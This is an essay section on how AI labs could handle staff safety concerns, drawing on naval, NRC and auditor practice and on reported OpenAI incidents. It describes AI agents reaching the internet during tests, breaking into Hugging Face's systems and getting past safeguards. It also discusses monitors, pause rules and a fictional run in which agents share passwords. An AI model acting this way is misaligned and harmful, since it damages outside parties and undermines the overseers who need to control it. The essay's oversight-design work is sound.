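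The security warnings at OpenAI are an even longer example. According to the five people who spoke to Reuters, staff told top leaders and the board that the company's controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain its technology with relative ease. Some of these warnings came before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo was bluntly titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The engineers moved to security work in August 2026, nearly four years after the first complaints. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

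Other industries have had the same trouble, including in two cases where the information was available. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank found in a stress test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned about the cold, but managers at NASA and its contractor launched anyway.

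Silence may still be a problem in labs, however. Reporters can find a warning in an email, but an unspoken doubt leaves no record, so the published cases would lean towards ignored warnings even if silence were more common. The missed signs before the Hugging Face breach were also close to silence, since the staff who saw them seem not to have raised them with anyone more senior.

Warnings that lead to no action can also discourage people from speaking up later. Beri and Baker found that doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged whistleblowers in 40 to 80 per cent of the cases they studied, as did fear of retaliation and social pressure. An OpenAI employee who knew how the executives had answered the two emails would have had less reason to write a third.

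The cases therefore support a limited version of the argument. OpenAI's main failure on slow questions, where staff know whom to write to, has been not responding well to concerns, while on fast operational questions it has been not getting odd observations to someone senior. There is too little evidence about other labs to say whether they are similar.

New evidence could overturn this view. OpenAI's records might show that most warnings led to changes and that reporters heard only about the exceptions, or confidential interviews might find many employees who had noticed the monitoring gap and told nobody. Methods for checking already exist. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends expert teams to nuclear plants to assess matters such as leadership, training and risk reporting, and suggests that AI developers could have to pass similar independent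 assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors assess whether a lab has a culture of actively looking for hidden faults, as well as whether it has policies. xAI plans to survey its employees about their predictions for AI progress, but asking what happened the last time they raised a concern would be more useful here.

### When superiors have heard the concern and decided wrongly

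The Navy also forbids its people to take reactor secrets outside, so a sailor has few options if her superiors listen carefully and still make the wrong choice. If the captain and Naval Reactors both reject her argument, she can go to an inspector general or use a few other official routes. Otherwise, she carries out the order. Lab staff who think their company is taking a terrible risk with other people's lives can reasonably find these options inadequate.

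This objection is largely right. The naval norms work inside an organisation that has a separate technical authority and a government above it. A lab has neither to the same degree, so its staff need ways to raise concerns outside the organisation more than sailors do. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study made their first report to someone outside their organisation, and over 80 per cent made their last report to an outsider. The study includes only people who eventually got through, but the pattern matches earlier research on whistleblowing and suggests that many people try harder to find an independent listener as a dispute goes on.

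Forceful backup would still help such a person. If she has stated the concern precisely, asked for a reason and taken it to the highest level inside the company, she can show an official or a court what the company knew and when. But forceful backup can't replace legal protection. A lab that cited the naval model as a reason to keep every dispute internal would impose the Navy's restriction without the independent oversight that makes it tolerable.

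### Operating a machine and predicting a technology

A reactor crew runs a machine that engineers understand, whereas lab staff argue about forecasts and strategy. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, another post on the problem, lists "Focus on operations, rather than strategy" among its high-reliability principles. If the principles work only for operations, they may not apply to the disputes that matter most.

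A commenter on *High reliability orgs and AI companies* goes further, predicting that most practices from aviation and medicine will fail to transfer. The commenter argues that checklists suit well-understood work, which most AI research is not. If a lab imports burdensome procedures that don't fit, staff will follow them only superficially and get used to ignoring them, a process sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. The commenter makes an exception for a culture of reporting, and for the lesson from airline accidents that crews can be too timid to correct a captain. These exceptions are fairly close to the two naval norms, so the commenter's argument doesn't rule those norms out.

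The disputes at OpenAI and across the industry fit the naval steps to different degrees.

| Dispute | Was there a standard? | How well the naval steps fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reaching the internet during tests | Yes, the environment should have been closed | Well |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, the safety tests | Well, and a question was enough |
| Monitoring of new models during tests | None that is public | Fairly well, since it is a technical question that a rule could settle |
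| Telling the police about a ChatGPT user | Yes, but people could disagree about "imminent" | Partly; staff could have challenged the rule itself |
| Model designs that hide a model's reasoning | None | Partly; staff can demand reasons but can't prove an error |
| The pace of the whole industry | None | Poorly, because no single lab can decide it |

The Hugging Face breach, the clearest case of harm to an outside company, came from disputes that fit the steps fairly well. So the objection limits the naval norms but doesn't make them useless. For the design and pacing disputes, the Naval Reactors practice of writing out the strongest arguments on both sides may be more useful than forceful backup. It doesn't require certainty, and it leaves a record that people can check when the forecast comes true or fails.

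Time is a bigger worry. A lab can adopt a rule about alerts in a week, but it can't quickly produce officers who have spent twenty years being corrected by their juniors. The LessWrong post cites a hospital group in Iowa that reported cutting its serious safety events to zero over most of a decade. The post calls the report's measure vague and takes the timeline only as a hint of how long a culture takes to change. Some lab leaders expect transformative AI in less time than the hospital group took.

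### The cost of constant challenge

Meier warns supervisors to expect hundreds of questions that point to no real fault. In a lab, senior researchers who answer such questions have less time for other work, which may include safety research. An employee who opposes a product for commercial or political reasons could also obstruct it by presenting her view as a safety concern, then raising another when someone has answered the first.

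A lab could probably spare the time to answer written concerns. If it received 100 before a release and a senior engineer spent two hours on each, that would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. These numbers are illustrative, because labs don't publish how many concerns they receive. For comparison, OpenAI had to pause training of its most advanced models in September after an agent got past its safeguards. That comparison relies on hindsight, though, since the company would have had to answer the mistaken warnings as well as the correct ones.

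Routine challenge can lose its value in another way. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member playing devil's advocate has limited effect if the others can tell that the dissent is only an exercise. A lab that made everyone file an objection before each launch might collect many forms without making better decisions.

Naval practice limits obstruction better than it limits the losses from stopping work. A challenge has to be about what is technically correct, and the objector has to say what she thinks is wrong and what would settle it. Once the engineer or the captain has heard her and given a reason, she can't keep the pump off by repeating the objection. The rocket controllers' "no-go" is limited in a similar way, because each controller speaks for their own system. A lab employee with an unlimited veto over anything that worried her would have more power than any sailor,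 and managers would have good reason to resist giving it to her.

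## How could a lab put forceful backup into practice?

A lab could let junior staff pause a test for a few hours, but not veto it, while someone with no stake in the test looks at the problem. The case below is fictional, including its times and sums of money. Most of the practices it describes already exist, either at a lab or at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civil nuclear regulator.

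### A Saturday night shift

A lab is testing how well its new model can hack. Two hundred agents are working through the night, and managers want the results by Thursday, when they will decide on a release date. The written test plan requires each agent to work alone and write files only in its own folder. A junior researcher is watching the run with the shift lead, a senior engineer on the project. Both have practised what to say and pressed the pause button in a rehearsal, because a single workshop made no clear difference to how experienced anaesthetists spoke up.

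At 21:10 the researcher sees one agent open a file, apparently a note, that another agent left in a shared software store. She doesn't know whether this matters, so she asks, "Agent 41 has just read a note from agent 17. They're supposed to work alone under the plan. Did anyone approve this?"

The lead replies that it's a hacking test and agents do odd things. Under the lab's rule, he has 30 minutes from her first question to show her an approval or agree that the agents are breaking the plan. At 21:25 she tries again: "I recommend that we pause. The agents are sharing notes, which isn't in the plan, and nobody has read them. If we can't find an approval by 21:40, I'll pause the run."

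At 21:40 the lead is still trying to reach the engineer who set up the store. The researcher presses the button and says, "I've paused the run and I'm calling the duty reviewer." The agents stop, and the system saves their work and the logs. She doesn't need the lead's consent, and he can't restart the run on his own.

The duty reviewer is a senior safety researcher from another part of the company, with no role in the project and no bonus tied to the release. The reviewer hears both of them by phone, reads all 63 notes, and has until midnight to decide whether the run may resume. Most of the notes are requests for a missing file, but three contain a password for the store.

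The researcher wants to restart every agent from scratch, because some of them have seen the passwords. The lead wants to carry on. The reviewer sides mostly with him and writes to both of them:

"The run resumes at 08:00. The agents were exchanging notes, which the plan does not allow. I have read the notes, and we have changed the passwords and made the store read-only. The researcher on shift wanted to restart all the agents. I decided against it because nothing in the notes would help an agent leave the test environment. If an agent writes outside its folder again, pause the run at once and call me."

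A copy goes to the board's safety committee. The researcher goes back to work, and she can't pause the run again for the same reason without new information.

### From a question to a pause

Her two challenges are a shortened version of the Navy's progression from a question to a report. Each time, she tells the lead what she saw and which rule it seems to break, so he can settle the matter by showing her an approval. She doesn't have to prove that the notes are dangerous, which she couldn't do on a Saturday night.

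The lead's first answer would have satisfied many people. It explains why agents might pass notes, but doesn't answer her question of whether anyone had approved it. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have accepted a similar explanation on 27 June, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The NRC has a formal procedure, called a differing professional opinion, for staff who disagree with a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2023) expects employees to talk to their supervisor first, with no time limit and no written record. That suits a dispute about a document, but AI agents keep working while people talk, so the lab needs to set a time limit.

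The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI connected its monitors, which check models' written reasoning and actions, to a system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the on-call staff had looked for a reason to stop.

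The word "false" could still cause trouble. The June alert was accurate, and staff knew which test had set it off, but someone in a hurry might call such an alert false because it has an innocent explanation. The fictional lab avoids this by asking whether the plan allows the behaviour.

OpenAI's rule also starts with a monitor, while the fictional case starts with a person. The company said in August that it would extend the same escalation process to problems that employees notice, but it was still defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause work or approve a restart. Paged responders can end an experiment, but it isn't clear whether a junior researcher who spots a problem herself can.

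The monitors may be good enough to give people time to act. OpenAI said in October that, in a replay, the monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). But the June alert came two weeks ahead and prevented nothing, because people decided to let the test run.

### What a pause costs

Suppose a pause costs C, an incident costs L, and p is the chance that the pause prevents an incident. On average the pause saves p × L, so it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

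All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | C | L | A pause pays if p is above | False alarms that one prevented incident can justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A night's computing sits idle | $50,000 | $20 million | 1 in 400 | 399 |
| The pause delays a release by a day | $2 million | $20 million | 1 in 10 | 9 |
| The same delay, counting harm to outsiders | $2 million | $200 million | 1 in 100 | 99 |

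In the first situation, 400 pauses cost $20 million, as much as the one incident they prevent, so the lab would break even at 399 false alarms for each real one.

The second row shows why a pause is much harder to justify late in a project, which is a reason to schedule tests with enough slack that losing a night doesn't delay the release. The third row matters because some of the harm from a lab's accident may fall on others, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. A lab that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely.

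The shift lead also weighs the tradeoff differently. A pause means he will probably miss Thursday's deadline, whereas an incident is unlikely and he might not get the blame for it. Even a conscientious lead could set the threshold for pausing too high, so the rule shouldn't leave the decision to him alone.

The formula is least useful for the worst risks. If L is the loss from a catastrophe, almost any doubt justifies a pause, and the lab would never finish a test. In practice, people's attention limits how often a lab can pause, and false alarms use up that attention.

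Suppose the lab does 10,000 runs a year and one of them would cause a $20 million incident. A monitor that wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless runs produces about 300 false alarms. If each false alarm leads to a $50,000 pause, the pauses cost about $15 million, so the scheme is worthwhile. At 5 per cent, there are about 500 false alarms, and the pauses cost about $25 million, which is more than the incident would.

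Even at 3 per cent, the staff get about six alarms a week, nearly all harmless. They will start to recognise the usual ones and restart runs after a glance. If this habit means they catch the real incident only half the time, the expected saving falls to $10 million, while the pauses still cost $15 million. The figure of 399 holds only if staff give the last false alarm as much attention as the first, which is unlikely.

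A lab can make pauses less disruptive by freezing only the agents involved. It can reserve automatic pauses for breaches of a written rule and refer less clear-cut anomalies to the staff on shift as questions. When the same harmless pattern keeps setting off alarms, someone should fix the cause, because staff who learn to ignore that pattern may also ignore a dangerous one that resembles it.

The lab can also occasionally plant a fault to see whether the people on shift catch it. OpenAI plans something similar, using automated probes to regularly test whether its controls work, but testing software doesn't show whether a tired person would still check properly. The company's August account of the new rules didn't include false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't do this calculation for its monitors.

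### Who hears the appeal

The NRC's procedure is the nearest existing model for the duty reviewer. An employee who has failed to resolve a disagreement informally fills in a form explaining the position she disagrees with, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and what she would do instead. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can suggest people to review it.

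A panel, normally of three, then examines the case. One member comes from her list if she provided one. The chair is usually from another office and can't be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel helped to form the position in dispute. Before it starts, the panel agrees with her on a summary of the issues. It is not supposed to consider her qualifications or possible motives, a rule that would be just as valuable in a lab.

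The panel only makes recommendations, and the head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official.

In a 2017 case, NRC staff let the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona keep a reactor running after one of its emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed ten days with one generator out of service, and the staff approved first 21 days and then 62. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager whose division oversaw the plant's inspectors, filed differing professional opinions against both approvals. The panel that reviewed them consisted of one of his nominees and three people chosen by management.

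According to Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, the panel made 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett. Under the agency's own guidance, staff were not to consider requests for more than 14 days, and the NRC had refused a nearly identical request from another plant. A majority of the panel still concluded that the approvals were right, and the director of the reactor regulation office made the final decision. Lochbaum, a long-standing critic of the agency, could not understand how the panel had reached its conclusion.

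The result is less strange than he suggests, because the staff could have ignored their own guidance and still been right that the reactor was safe to run. But management had picked most of the panel, and the head of the responsible office made the final decision, so a sceptic had good reason to doubt the result.

The fictional lab therefore lets its reviewer decide rather than recommend. Its chief executive could still overrule the reviewer, as chief executives nearly always can, but would have to do so in writing and inform the board.

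Speed is the other difficulty. The NRC's goals in 2023 were 135 business days for a decision and 77 more for an appeal, over 40 working weeks in total. The process often took longer. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, collected more than 400 concerns about the agency's formal procedures for disagreement, and its tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness. The subject also came up at a June 2025 workshop of former commissioners, senior leaders and staff convened by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

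In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion to between 11 and 21 business days (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). It now ranks cases by safety importance and frees the assigned staff from other work until they finish. Two trials of the faster approach averaged seven and a half days, but both involved objections to draft documents, which the NRC handles separately from differing professional opinions.

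Even 11 days is far too long to leave a test running or paused. A lab needs the reviewer to answer questions about the run within hours, and something like the NRC's slower procedure for disputes about the rules behind the run. If the researcher thinks the plan itself is careless about shared software, she can make that case in writing the following week.

### A reason in writing

NRC decision-makers must give the employee their reasons in writing, in enough detail for an independent reader to understand them. Similarly, Harrison notes that a decision-maker at the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, must write a memo explaining any decision that goes against a recommendation.

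The reviewer's message to the researcher does the same in a few sentences. It includes her proposal and the reason for rejecting it, so she can check whether the reviewer understood her. The reviewer also commits in it to what would change the decision, and anybody who reads it after an accident can see who decided and what they knew. OpenAI's process for safety concerns guarantees less, since the person who raised a concern may learn only that the review has ended.

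The NRC also expects an employee whose objection is overruled to carry out the tasks that follow from the decision. The lab could instead let her move to other work without a penalty, because it can usually find someone else for a Sunday shift, while a ship can't easily replace a watchstander at sea.

There doesn't seem to be a public tally of how often the NRC's procedure changes a decision. According to Nuclear News, staff use the two formal routes, one for drafts and one for established positions, about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. This suggests that a lab would get few formal appeals, though the slowness of the NRC's procedure may have discouraged staff from using it.

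Many of Harrison's interviewees agreed that the programme would be worth keeping even if it never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. That principle is fair, but a lab should worry if its programme never changes a decision.

### Telling an auditor

On Monday the researcher may want an outsider's opinion. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (Reuters, October 2026) describes the agreement that comes closest to giving her one. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

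Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether models behave as intended), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At a company with this policy, the researcher could probably show METR the notes, the logs and the reviewer's message.

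The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The first two exclusions would rarely matter to her, but the third might matter a great deal if a new design had made the agents' written reasoning hard to follow. She could tell METR that she couldn't follow what the agents were doing, but she couldn't give the reason. The dispute that Mikita Balesni raised at OpenAI was about such designs, so an agreement like this wouldn't have covered the central question. Reuters quotes a person familiar with earlier negotiations as saying that information the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

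Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and most have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic agreed.

Even when a lab gives auditors access, its employees may not know what they are allowed to tell them. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wants companies to set clear rules for how staff deal with auditors, the Hindustan Times reports. He says the company faulted him for using "unsanctioned channels". With a short set of rules, he could have known in advance which channels were allowed.

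The fictional lab's rules would fit on a page. Staff may discuss any test, log or safety decision with auditors on a published list without asking a manager first. A second list gives the forbidden subjects, with examples. Anyone unsure about a subject asks a named person, who replies within one working day. The lab corrects, rather than dismisses, anyone who makes an honest mistake and reports it promptly.

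The hardest part is choosing the channel. Staff will be more careful about what they say on the company's chat system because managers could read it. With disappearing messages, nobody can later prove what they did or didn't reveal. As a compromise, the auditor could keep the record and release it only to an agreed neutral person if the company alleges a leak. This would have protected both sides in the OpenAI dispute, but a lab would have to trust the auditor's security.

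### How the scheme would fail

Asking questions can become a ritual. If managers praise shifts for asking questions, or set a quota, every log will soon contain one. When this happens, the lead answers nearly all of them within a minute and none ever delays anything. That could also mean the tests are going well, so the lab needs the planted faults to tell the difference. If a shift logs a question every night but misses an agent that is openly breaking the plan, it is asking questions only as a routine.

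The person who hears an appeal may also have set the release schedule. This conflict of interest can develop gradually, for example when a reorganisation puts the reviewer under an executive responsible for launches. Anyone can check for it by comparing the names on the appeals with those on the release plan. A subtler sign would be a reviewer who upholds most pauses in quiet months but lifts them in the weeks before a launch.

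The NRC has a mild version of this problem. Its executive director, Mike King, hears appeals and is also in charge of speeding up the agency's decisions. He told Nuclear News that many of the disputed issues are "not all that safety significant". He may well be right, and none of this means he would judge an appeal unfairly, but an employee whose objection is holding up a licence might hesitate to send it to him.

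Unanswered reports are the easiest failure to detect if somebody keeps a list. Each entry needs the date of the concern, the date of the answer and the answer itself. In a September 2026 letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that deal with the NRC's budget, asked the agency for every formal staff objection to its current reforms and management's response to each. A lab could send its board and auditors a similar list every quarter. They would easily notice missing answers, as well as any answer that gave only the release date, like the one OpenAI's executives reportedly sent to the two employees who warned them about monitoring.

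The number of concerns on the list is not very informative because, as Harrison points out, it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. He thinks it would be better to judge, at the end of each case, how well the people involved kept to the agency's stated values. He also warns that a bad experience can deter both the person who complained and others from speaking up in the future.

The lab should therefore also check how the researcher is treated afterward. The NRC forbids supervisors to mark people down for using its procedure and tells them to allow work time for preparing a case. A manager who resents the lost Saturday night probably won't say so in a performance review. He is more likely to leave the researcher off the next few shifts and say he needs more experienced people, so the lab would have to compare the shift rotas from before and after the pause.
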